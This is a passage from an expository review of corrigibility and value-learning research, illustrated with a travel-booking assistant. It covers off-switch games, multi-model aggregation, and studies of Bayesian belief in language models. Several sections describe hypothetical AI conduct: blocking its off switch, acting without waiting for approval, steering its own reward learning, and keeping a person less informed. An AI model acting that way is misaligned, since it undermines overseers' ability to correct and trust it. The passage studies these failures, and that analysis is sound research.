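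The bonus gives the agent no reason to care about what comes after the switch. An assistant that will be switched to saving money tomorrow would spend the user's whole budget today to save her five minutes. The agent also has no particular reason to preserve the mechanism that changes its values, and it might build other agents without one. The method makes the agent indifferent to correction, which is safer than resistance, but designers would still have to protect the means of correcting it.

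### Learning facts that the agent can't change

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while optimising for it. Such an agent may push the learning in one direction, refuse to learn, or "learn" something it already knew. It may even choose actions that are worse than an alternative under every reward function it considers possible.

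They define two properties that prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to optimise. It is uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

For the booking assistant, the fact might be what the user would have said last Monday, before the assistant had spoken to her. The assistant can't change that now, so it gains nothing by asking leading questions. But this rule would also ignore anything she has reconsidered since then. A designer who wants the assistant to follow real changes of mind has to specify which later influences count, and the assistant's own emissions figures would be a difficult case.

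An assistant with an uninfluenceable learning rule could still block its off switch. It would have no incentive to distort the evidence, but it might expect to collect that evidence better if it kept running. Removing the incentive to manipulate therefore doesn't solve the problem of fully updated deference.

### When each player sees something different

So far, the person has known everything relevant that the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files with a machine's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the machine can see which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following to both players.

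| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always waits for approval, the person should approve on version 2.0, where the average payoff is positive, and refuse on version 1.0. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without waiting and seeks approval only for modern code, the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best strategy, therefore, the machine bypasses the person when the code is legacy, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its objective.

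Part of the benefit arises because the machine waits only with modern code, so the person can infer from its waiting that the code is modern. A simple message would work better. If the machine always waited and told her which type of code it had, she would approve only the two good combinations, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person has all the information the machine has, or the machine can tell her everything it has seen, there is an optimal strategy in which the machine always waits. If the machine has all the information she has, there is an optimal strategy in which it never waits. Both results hold even when neither can see the full situation.

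Between these extremes, partial improvements in information or communication can reduce the person's control. In another version of the game, there are three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. The machine should always wait if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but if she sees the whole number, it should wait for one type of code and run the other without asking. Seeing the whole number raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3. Reducing what the machine knows can also make it wait less. Letting it send one more message can too, and in some games this changes the best strategy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

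A less sophisticated person may not notice what the machine's decision to wait reveals. In that case, giving her more information can lower the payoff for both players, so the machine may have an incentive to keep her less informed.

By the payoffs in these games, the person benefits when the machine bypasses her. Garber and colleagues still consider this a concern because the payoff may omit some of what she wants, as in the earlier cases of misspecification. They study only a single round with a rational person who can give feedback without lowering the payoff, and they don't know how often such games arise in practice. Their results do show that uncertainty about someone's values doesn't guarantee that the machine will defer to that person, even before it has learned all it can.

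### A separate term for deference

If deference can't follow reliably from uncertainty, designers could make the machine value deference directly. Aran Nayebi develops this approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction. The standard he uses requires the machine to shut down when people ask, not stop them from asking, not try to cause its own shutdown, build only successors that meet the same standard, and otherwise pursue its task.

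He first proves that no single stream of reward can meet this standard in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the machine can tamper with its reward to raise it permanently to more than twice the normal maximum, and some catastrophes earn a positive reward. The result applies to agents that count the altered reward as real reward. It is less damaging to an assistance game, where the machine tries to maximise the human's reward and altering a signal wouldn't increase that reward.

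Nayebi's machine instead adds up five separate terms, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference is +1 if the machine waits for approval, and −1 if it acts or shuts itself off without waiting.
2. Switch access carries a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the machine tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact carries a penalty of up to 1 for changing which other goals remain achievable.
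5. Task utility measures ordinary usefulness and lies between −B and B.

The weights have to be far enough apart that success at the task can never outweigh a violation of the first four terms. Suppose B is 10 and the weights on deference, truthfulness, low impact and the task are 73, 42, 41 and 1. A machine that acts without waiting loses 2 × 73 = 146 on deference. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on the other three terms, so it waits.

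This reason to wait doesn't weaken as the machine learns. It also doesn't depend on what the human and the machine each know, so the machine waits with both types of code in the file-deletion game. If the machine says nothing about the code, the expected payoff falls from 1.75 to 1. The truthfulness term forbids it to lie about the code, but doesn't by itself require it to volunteer the information.

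Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and being useful are independent. A machine can obey every order to stop and still do harm overall. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the person refuses every plan she should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. The user who hasn't seen any emissions figures wouldn't reject a flight because of its emissions, so a perfectly deferential assistant would book it.

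No experiments have tested the design, and Nayebi says it isn't ready to use with current language models. Developers would have to train a system to estimate the five terms, and those estimates would contain errors. He proves that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors, and that this limit is lower when the weights leave wider margins. In the example above, the margin on deference is a single point, so even a small error could make the machine act without waiting.

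The machine still maximises one number, because the terms of its objective are combined in a weighted sum. In the assistance game, the machine defers because it is uncertain about what people want, whereas here deference is part of the objective. The designers have to choose that part correctly in advance, though it is much shorter than a list of everything people value.

### Whether a collection accepts correction more readily

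Armstrong's first condition lets us ask the same question about a collection of models. The answer below is an inference from how the specialist algorithm works, not an experimental result.

Suppose two specialists have equal weight, and "cheap" gives a probability of 0.8 to the user's next choice being cheap, while "fast" gives 0.2. The mixture gives 0.5. If she chooses the cheap trip, the weight of "cheap" rises to 0.8, and otherwise it falls to 0.2. By the mixture's forecast, these average to 0.5, so the collection as a whole can't expect to shift its own weights. But by the forecast of "cheap", its weight should on average rise to

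0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The expected gain for "Fast" is just as large. If individual models choose questions to increase their own influence, each will favour those on which it disagrees with the others. That could be useful, since those questions test the models best.

It becomes harmful when a model can also affect the answer. Suppose "cheap" controls the order of trips on the screen and puts the coach first. The user, who has no strong preference, now picks the cheap trip 7 times out of 10. After ten choices, the odds on "cheap" are 4⁴, or 256 to 1. This can happen without any planning by the model. If a collection contains many models that display trips differently, the ones whose displays happen to produce choices that confirm them will gain influence.

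The remedy resembles Armstrong's. If both forecasts accounted for the order of the trips, "fast" would also predict more cheap choices when the coach came first, so those choices would reduce its weight less. As with a single Bayesian learner, this works only if someone thought to include the order in the models.

A dominant model may also be hard to displace. If "fast" has nearly all the weight, so that the assistant books only flights, specialists that cover train journeys never become active and cannot gain weight. If the existing models could vote on whether to add a model about emissions, with votes in proportion to weight, "fast" could block it.

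The specialist algorithm gives models no such vote. It updates the weights by a fixed rule, and the designers decide which models to add. A model that performs badly can lose influence to other models without its consent, which is an advantage over a planner that can protect its own objective. But this protection depends on the collection's joint decisions being unable to affect the rule or the designers. If they can, a dominant model that plans ahead has the same reason to interfere as a single optimiser.

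Designers could also add a member that always recommends asking the user. Because this member makes no predictions, the algorithm would never change its weight. It would keep the influence the designers gave it however confident the other models became, much like the deference term in Nayebi's design.

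## From many models to one decision

If half of the booking assistant's models score the flight higher and half score the coach higher, the assistant still has to book one trip. It could add up the models' scores and book the trip with the highest total, but then it would be maximising a single objective again. Defenders of the single objective think any sensible way of combining models amounts to this. Ngo thinks the models in a collection should keep some separate control over what the collection does, and he has proposed a design for this.

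### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group has little choice about how to combine its members' utilities if four assumptions hold:

- Each member ranks uncertain prospects by expected utility.
- The group does so too.
- The group and its members all assign the same probabilities to events.
- If every member considers one prospect at least as good as another, so does the group.

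The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, apart from a constant:

U_group(o) = Σ w_i · U_i(o)

The fourth assumption makes the group's expected utility for a prospect depend only on the members' expected utilities for it. For each member and for the group, the expected utility of a coin toss between two prospects is the average of the two prospects' expected utilities. Only a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities satisfies both conditions for all such mixtures.

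The theorem's only constraint on the weights is that none can be negative. When the models are rival hypotheses about one user, the obvious weights are their probabilities. The weighted sum is then the average utility function that an uncertain assistant already maximises.

The assumption of shared probabilities rarely fits a collection of models, which exist because they predict different things. Andrew Critch has studied what happens without it. Two members with different beliefs both expect to gain by betting their influence on the outcome before the facts are known. If they start with equal weights, and one gave a probability of 0.8 to what then happened while the other gave 0.2, the first ends up with four times the second's influence. Bayes' rule and the specialist algorithm multiply weights in the same way. But here the better forecaster also gains control over the group's goals, so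 the model that predicted the user's missed 6 a.m. flights would choose her trips.

### Dividing the cake

Ngo illustrates what he dislikes about weighted sums with two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value every extra cake equally. If there are ten cakes and Alice gets c of them, the merged agent's utility is

w_A · c + w_B · (10 − c)

Whichever of Alice and Bob has the larger weight gets all ten cakes, because each cake moved to that person raises the total. If the weights are equal, every division scores the same, and a tiny bribe could determine which one is chosen. No weights make an equal split better than every other division. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes, but an expected utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to both of its possible results, and the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

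Critics reply that agents with these utilities should welcome an all-or-nothing deal. Suppose their joint budget will buy 12 cakes for one of them or 8 for the other, and nobody knows yet whose will be cheaper. If they split the budget equally, each gets 6 cakes or 4, for an average of 5. If they agree to maximise the total number of cakes, the one with cheaper cakes gets 12 and the other gets none, so each expects 6. The extreme result disappears if each cake is worth less than the one before. If utility is the square root of the number of cakes, equal weights give each agent 5 out of 10, and weights of 2 to 1 give Alice 8 and Bob 2.

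This reply also has a general version. A merger wastes nothing if no alternative would give one agent more expected utility without giving the other less. For each such merger, as long as the agents can use lotteries, some set of weights gives it at least as high a score as any alternative. In the cake example those weights are equal, and the coin toss just picks one of the tied divisions.

Ngo agrees, but thinks the argument fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Agents usually learn each other's utilities and costs by asking, and under the deal above, each would gain by claiming that its own cakes were cheap. An agent that discovers it will never get any cake has a reason to break the agreement. The agents also can't foresee every case. If an ally of Alice's later offers the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, it isn't clear whether Bob's money should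 pay for them.

He would therefore have agents bargain over a decision procedure and choose one under which each agent does best by following it honestly. For example, when one agent cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly, and neither has to report a utility function.

How far this applies to the booking assistant depends on what its models can do. A specialist that only makes forecasts can't lie about its utilities or break a deal. Those problems arise if the models plan ahead, or if they represent people who do. Unforeseen cases, however, are a problem for every collection of models.

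### Rejecting the independence axiom

Harsanyi's second assumption requires the group to obey the axioms behind expected utility. One of these, the independence axiom, requires that anyone who prefers B to A also prefers a gamble that gives C with probability p and otherwise B to the same gamble with A in place of B. Garrabrant rejects this axiom because a fair group may care about what its members could have had.

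His example is a married couple who must decide where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, which he would love and Alice likes about as much as Boston. The utilities below are illustrative.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Instead of adding the expected utilities, the couple could multiply them, as in the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. Without the job, Boston scores 4 × 5 = 20 and Atlanta 6 × 2 = 12, so they choose Boston. While the job offer is still possible, falling back on Boston scores 4 × 9 = 36 and falling back on Atlanta scores 4.4 × 8.4 = 36.96. Bob has already had a good chance of getting what he wants, so Alice gets her way if the offer doesn't come. Adding the utilities with fixed weights would give the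 same fallback in both cases.

The obvious objection is that the couple can be exploited, because once the offer has fallen through, someone could charge them a fee to swap Atlanta for Boston. Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse, because they keep to the policy they would have chosen at the start. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable, and that the agents most content with their own way of deciding may be those that violate it.

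Critics have two other replies. The first is that Bob could have Boston and compensate Alice, which might leave both better off. Garrabrant assumes that they have no efficient way to do this. The second is that "Atlanta after Bob nearly got California" is a different outcome from plain "Atlanta", so a utility function can score them differently. This preserves the axiom, but the utility function must then depend on every chance that each member has had. For an assistant that makes thousands of decisions, such a function would be much harder to learn than the values of some trips.

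### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo calls his own proposal coalitional agency. On this view, an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and these may have subagents of their own. He suggests a separate mechanism for each part of a decision: a prediction market for beliefs, an auction for actions and a vote for values.

The market would work like the one in logical induction. A market is less suitable for choosing actions, because a trader can profit from predicting any one step of a plan, but the plan succeeds only if someone coordinates all its steps. So Ngo would let subagents bid for the right to carry out a whole plan, using a method from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023).

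Their agent faces a series of decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1. For every decision, each of its hypotheses recommends an option and promises a reward:

1. The hypotheses bid for control. None can bid more than its current wealth.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option it recommends.
3. The winner pays the reward it promised and receives the reward that actually follows.
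4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance from time to time, so that those with little money eventually get another chance.

Suppose "fast" and "clean" both start with a wealth of 1. "Fast" promises 0.9 for a flight, wins, and earns only 0.5, so its wealth falls to 0.6. On the next trip, "clean" can outbid it by promising 0.7 for a train. If the train earns 0.7, "clean" stays at 1 and keeps winning until allowances raise the wealth of "fast" above 0.7. A hypothesis therefore loses wealth when it exaggerates, whereas a system that simply followed the plan with the highest claimed value would encourage exaggeration.

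Oesterheld and colleagues require that a rational agent's estimates not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. The agent may keep rejecting a hypothesis that predicts higher rewards than it does only if tests show the rewards falling further and further short of the hypothesis's predictions. The researchers prove that if one option can always be shown to give at least a certain reward, such an agent learns to average at least that reward.

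These agents aren't designed to maximise expected utility, but they do so when that is feasible. It isn't feasible when, for example, an agent must choose between a certain 0.5 and a box that contains 1 if the agent turns it down and 0 if the agent takes it. An agent that knew everything in advance, including its own choice, would contradict itself, because if it knew it would take the 0.5, it would also know that the box contained 1 and would prefer the box. An agent that learns from auctions finds that the box contains 0 whenever it takes it, so it takes the 0.5.

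The auction needs a source of rewards, and supplying them is the hard part for a value learner. Ngo's design uses voting to do this. The vote produces a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent could judge each plan by how closely its results match that distribution. Between votes, the coalition would optimise for a single target. Unlike an ordinary maximiser, it would have members who could change that target.

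One critic doubts that a coalition would stay a coalition. Pressure to perform well could turn its subagents into parts of a single agent with one purpose, much as the specialised organisms in a Portuguese man o' war behave like one animal. Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal maximisers would act alike in the limit of perfect planning. But he thinks real agents will stay far from that limit, and that until they reach it they need subagents that can object to a clever plan without sharing the planner's concepts. For example, a model of the user's past holidays might predict that she'll hate an itinerary with four connections, even if it can't find the fault in the planner's reasoning. Ngo describes the proposal as vague and tentative.

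### A parliament of three models

For the vote, Ngo draws on *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021), which considers how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory is given delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

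The booking assistant could use the same method with three models, "fast", "cheap" and "clean", which hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the votes.

| Model | Share | Flight | Coach | Sleeper train | Day train |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Cheap | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Clean | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

If each model votes for its favourite, the flight wins with probability 0.5, the coach with 0.3 and the sleeper with 0.2. The models' expected scores, each on its own scale, are then 5, 3 and 2. If they all vote for the day train, the scores are 7, 6 and 8. Even "fast", with half the votes, does better by compromising, because its favourite would otherwise lose half the time. Under ordinary majority rule, a model with slightly more than half the votes could decide the outcome alone.

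The deal has to be binding because each model would otherwise do best by voting for its favourite. With the other votes fixed, a model's vote affects only its own share of the lottery. If "fast" went back to the flight while the others kept voting for the day train, its expected value would rise from 7 to 8.5. Designers can enforce such deals in software more easily than politicians can in a parliament.

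Bargaining also rewards threats, as Ngo points out. Suppose a cancelled trip is worth −30 to both "fast" and "cheap", and "clean", which has a fifth of the votes, threatens to vote to cancel unless everyone votes for the sleeper. If "fast" and "cheap" refuse and vote for their favourites, their expected values are 5 − 6 = −1 and 3 − 6 = −3. Both do better by accepting the sleeper, which is worth 0 to them, so "clean" gets its favourite trip every time.

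A real lottery would sometimes choose an option that almost no delegates support. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes actually wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can stipulate that they never discover the real rule. Models that learn from results would probably adapt to the real rule, and those with the most votes would then gain less from compromising.

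Without bargaining, the parliament resembles a linear pool, which averages the members' probabilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this pool to choosing a dictator at random. They treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and measure its welfare by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurs. They prove that a linear pool can't make any member better off than it would be alone without making another worse off. A logarithmic pool, the weighted product described earlier, can make every member better off if there are at least three possible outcomes.

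The day train shows how this can happen. One member gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.90 and 0.01 to the flight, the day train and the coach, and the other gives 0.01, 0.90 and 0.09. Alone, each has an expected welfare of −0.36. Averaging their probabilities lowers this to −0.45, because it raises the chance of each member's lowest-ranked outcome. The equally weighted product raises the day train's probability to 0.94 and each member's welfare to −0.32. With only two outcomes, a gain for one member is always a loss for the other. The result depends on treating a model's predictions as its preferences, which would be a mistake for a model that predicts missed flights. The logarithmic pool is also closely related to Harsanyi's sum, because it takes a weighted sum of the members' log-probabilities and converts it back into probabilities.

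### Whether the parliament differs from a weighted sum

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that would not win under a weighted sum. For example, one of two equally likely theories might score option A at 10 and option B at 1, while the other reverses these scores and both give a compromise 5. Whatever the weights, A or B totals at least 5.5, so the compromise never has the highest weighted sum. But delegates who maximise expected value wouldn't choose it either, because an even lottery between A and B gives each of them 5.5. They would choose it only if they disliked risk or the rules excluded such lotteries. In the booking example, the compromise wins under a weighted sum without any bargaining. With the models' shares as weights, the day train scores 6.9 and the flight 5.

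The parliament does protect against a model whose scores are far larger than the others'. If the scores from "clean" were 100 times larger, a weighted sum would always choose the sleeper, which would score 200 against about 165 for the day train. In the parliament, "clean" would still have only a fifth of the votes.

This protection makes the parliament's decisions less consistent. Imagine three equal groups of delegates, who rank the options as follows:

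- flight, train, coach
- train, coach, flight
- coach, flight, train

In separate majority votes, the flight beats the train, the train beats the coach and the coach beats the flight. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* how someone could exploit such a cycle. An assistant that starts with a flight would swap it for the coach, then the coach for the train, and then pay a small fee to get the flight back. Newberry and Ord note that the parliament could avoid an inconsistent series of choices by settling every future decision in one session, but that would be far too complex to carry out. So a parliament can avoid behaving like one fixed utility function, but it then risks making decisions that all its members would regret.

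### Putting utilities on one scale

Adding utilities from different models requires deciding how much a point in one model counts relative to a point in another, and the user's choices can't settle this. One method is to give each model's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. Another is to divide each model's scores by their standard deviation, so that all models have the same variance. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses this second method as variance voting.

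The two methods can disagree. For example, in a choice between a flight, a coach, a train and a hire car, the "fast" model might give 10 to the flight and 0 to the rest, while the "clean" model gives 10 to the coach and the train and 0 to the other two. If each model's scores are rescaled to run from its worst option to its best, and the models have equal weights, the flight, coach and train tie. If the scores are rescaled to have equal variances instead, the flight wins by 2.31 to 2.00. This is because a model that favours one option among many has a smaller standard deviation, so each of its points counts for more after rescaling.

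Variance voting also makes the result depend on options that no model ranks first. With weights of 0.52 for "clean" and 0.48 for "fast", the train beats the flight by 1.10 to 1.02 when the hire car isn't on the list. When the hire car is added, with a score of 0 from both models, the flight wins by 1.11 to 1.04. The parliament avoids the need for a common scale by fixing each model's number of votes in advance, but a model can then gain influence over a decision that matters more for its value only by giving up influence over another.

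### When the models stand for people

When the models stand for different people, such as Ana and Ben, someone also has to choose how much each person counts.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, put off this choice by learning a separate policy for each group of similar people. They assume that people roughly agree on what each value means but differ in how much weight they give it. Ana and Ben can agree about which trip is faster even though Ana puts 0.8 of her weight on speed and Ben only 0.2. For group l, the reward is

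R_l(s, a) = W_l · R(s, a)

where R lists how well action a in situation s serves each value, and W_l holds the group's weights.

The algorithm starts from a fixed set of comparisons between pairs of behaviours. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best fit their answers, adjusts the rewards and weights, and trains the policies. It then asks people to compare new behaviour from those policies and repeats the process.

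The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated people. In one test, 15 firefighters balanced professional practice against saving lives whatever the consequences. In the other, 28 drivers balanced reaching their destination against safety and comfort. In the table, agreement is the share of each person's comparisons that their group's weights predicted correctly. Loss is the largest shortfall in utility compared with a set of reference policies.

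| Method | Firefighters: agreement | Firefighters: loss | Drivers: agreement | Drivers: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups learned from fixed comparisons | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| Earlier method that doesn't learn groups | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

In the firefighter test, the first two methods predicted people's comparisons about equally well, but the first produced far worse policies. As with PoE-World, accurate prediction didn't guarantee good decisions. The second method seems to have done better because its questions were about behaviour that the policies actually produced.

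The new algorithm usually found four groups among the firefighters, who had five different sets of weights. It sorted the drivers, who had 14 sets, into four to six groups. Sometimes two groups with different weights ended up with the same policy. The researchers haven't yet tried this version on real people, whose weights may change with the situation.

Within each group, the policy still maximises one weighted sum. Separate policies are enough if Ana and Ben travel separately, since the assistant can book her a flight and him a coach. If they want to travel together, the assistant has to choose one trip for both, and the algorithm has no rule for making that choice.

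## Tests of whether trained systems revise their picture of a user

The booking assistant updates by a rule its designers choose. A language model has only the habits its training produced, so researchers have to test whether it learns from a user's choices. Good recommendations don't show that the model holds a belief about the user, because a well-chosen habit could produce them too.

An early experiment avoided this problem by building uncertainty into its agents. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths had agents choose repeatedly from a list of actions and scored each choice using people's moral judgements. The agents had one objective, a high score, and kept uncertain estimates of what each action would earn. They learned faster, and did less harm while learning, when their sense of which actions were similar was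 closest to people's. But they saw a score after every action, which a booking assistant wouldn't.

### Recommending flights over five rounds

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task much like the booking assistant's. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and learns which one a simulated user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high or low values, or doesn't care. That makes 624 possible users, leaving out the one who doesn't care about any feature. After each round, the researchers test the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers.

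With only 624 possible users, they could also build an exact Bayesian learner, which starts with equal probabilities for all of them and updates by Bayes' rule. For example, if three flights differed only in price and the user picked the cheapest, the learner could rule out the 250 users who would rather pay more. It recommends the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing.

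The researchers then trained three models on recorded conversations. In one version of the recordings, the assistant always recommended the right flight. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian learner, which often guessed wrong. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian learner's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
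| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Before training, these models learned almost nothing from the user's choices. Asking them to reason step by step or giving them 30 rounds didn't help much. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use rules of thumb, such as assuming everyone wants the cheapest option. The best of the larger models, Llama 3 70B, improved from 45% to 58%, and people who tried the task improved from 39% to 47%. All these models are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether newer ones that reason in words would benefit from the same training.

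Training on the Bayesian learner's guesses, even though some were wrong, worked better than training on the right answers. In the first round, nothing in the conversation reveals what the user wants, so a model trained on the right answer has to imitate knowledge it can't have, whereas the learner's guess depends only on evidence the model can also see. The skill carried over to other tasks. On hotels, Gemma reached 66% after training on the guesses, 53% after training on the answers and 37% without training. On a shopping site with real products, where an exact Bayesian learner would be very hard to write, the figures were 73%, 61% and 54%.

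With 500 real people as users, the untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve, since most people have predictable tastes, such as liking cheap flights. The trained models did improve, and those trained on the exact Bayesian learner's guesses beat the learner itself. The learner assumed that choices follow preferences faithfully, but real people sometimes chose flights that conflicted with the preferences they had stated. This looks like misspecification again, because the learner updates correctly from a wrong account of how people choose.

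The models' only training objective was to predict the next words of the recorded conversations, which did not require a distribution over users. Yet when the simulated user asked, for instance, how much she cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5, the trained models answered fairly accurately. Recommendations the researchers calculated from these ratings were generally better than those the models made directly, which suggests that the models weren't fully using the information they had.

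### What the flight models encode

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for that information inside the Gemma models. They distinguish between acting like a Bayesian, encoding the beliefs a Bayesian would have, using those beliefs, and turning them into choices by expected utility.

On the first, the guess-trained model made the same recommendation as the exact learner 84% of the time, and the answer-trained model did so 69% of the time. For the second, the researchers used linear probes, simple formulas trained to read a quantity from a model's internal activations. From about the fifteenth of Gemma's 42 layers, the probes could read probabilities for each of the user's preferences that roughly matched the exact learner's. The guess-trained model encoded these probabilities more accurately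 than the answer-trained model did, and the untrained model didn't encode them.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model used the encoded belief, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the user clearly wanted, say, low prices, and blended the average into the activations for other conversations. If recommendations depend on the encoded belief, they should change when the new belief would change the exact learner's choice, and otherwise stay the same. The guess-trained model's recommendations followed this pattern 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the answer-trained model, where chance is 50%. Random changes to the activations of the same size had hardly any effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still read the belief, but altering it there no longer changed the recommendation.

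Finally, Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated the best flight directly from the beliefs that the probes had read. For the guess-trained model, the result agreed with the exact learner 86% of the time, only 2 points more than the model's own recommendations did. For the answer-trained model, it agreed 78% of the time, 9 points more than that model's recommendations, so the answer-trained model had learned more about the user than its recommendations showed.

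The guess-trained model still isn't a copy of the Bayesian learner. Its belief is spread over many layers and words, and changing it at a single point had no effect. The researchers also restricted which parts of the conversation the model could combine. Its agreement with the exact learner fell from 84% to 56% when it had to carry a running summary from round to round, but only to 68% when it could gather the evidence all at once. So the model, unlike the booking assistant, probably doesn't use each posterior as the next prior. But shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to its accuracy, as we would expect of a Bayesian learner. By contrast, *Everything Is Prediction*, a review of Bayesian ideas in machine learning, notes that the order of examples often affects language models' predictions.

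Models without this special training also form editable pictures of their users. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compressed what a model infers about a person, such as gender or education, into 128 numbers. They chose the numbers so that a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation would answer questions about the user as the original did. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the numbers changed the targeted answer 78% of the time, versus 13% for a random edit. Changing the user's inferred income from middle to low can make the model suggest cheaper trips. The edits also changed 37% of answers about other attributes, so these beliefs aren't neatly separate. Because they are beliefs about what kind of person the user is, they can act as a prior on what she wants but may be only stereotypes.

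In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied behaviour instead of activations. They found that inferred beliefs generally predict the outputs of more capable models better, and that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

### An assistant that guesses the plan of a house

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft system mentioned earlier, is designed to have an explicit belief. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained it to help someone build a house whose plan only that person can see. Both players gain a point for each correct block they place or remove and lose one for each mistake, so they share one objective, as in any assistance game. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, too many to give each a probability, so the assistant's neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each location.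 It also predicts the person's next action, and during training a search procedure uses both predictions to plan. The network learns to make these predictions from simulated games in which the researchers know the plan, without applying Bayes' rule.

The best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't predict the plan separately, built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the person wanted and how to help from the same noisy reward. That version also earned points only for blocks it placed itself, and they warn that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

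They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants that learn by imitation, using a more realistic simulated person.

| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks the simulated person placed or removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts what the person will do next | 2.3% | 240 |
| The same, then trained to copy an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

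Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The comparison is less decisive than it looks from the numbers. The imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning on a reward model, the usual next step in training chat assistants, because people would find it hard to judge single moves in the game. The assistant also had much less to learn than it would if it were learning someone's values, because it knew the scoring rule and the plan never changed. The results do show that an assistance game can work with a huge number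 of possible goals.

The explicit distribution may matter more for training than for use. When the researchers turned off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well. It no longer used its explicit probabilities to plan, although the same network produced both the probabilities and the actions.

### Preferences that change during a conversation

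In *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), simulated users talk to an assistant for six months, and some of their preferences change after life events. The user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. For example, someone who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to want direct advice. The model later has to choose between five replies, one of which fits the old preference.

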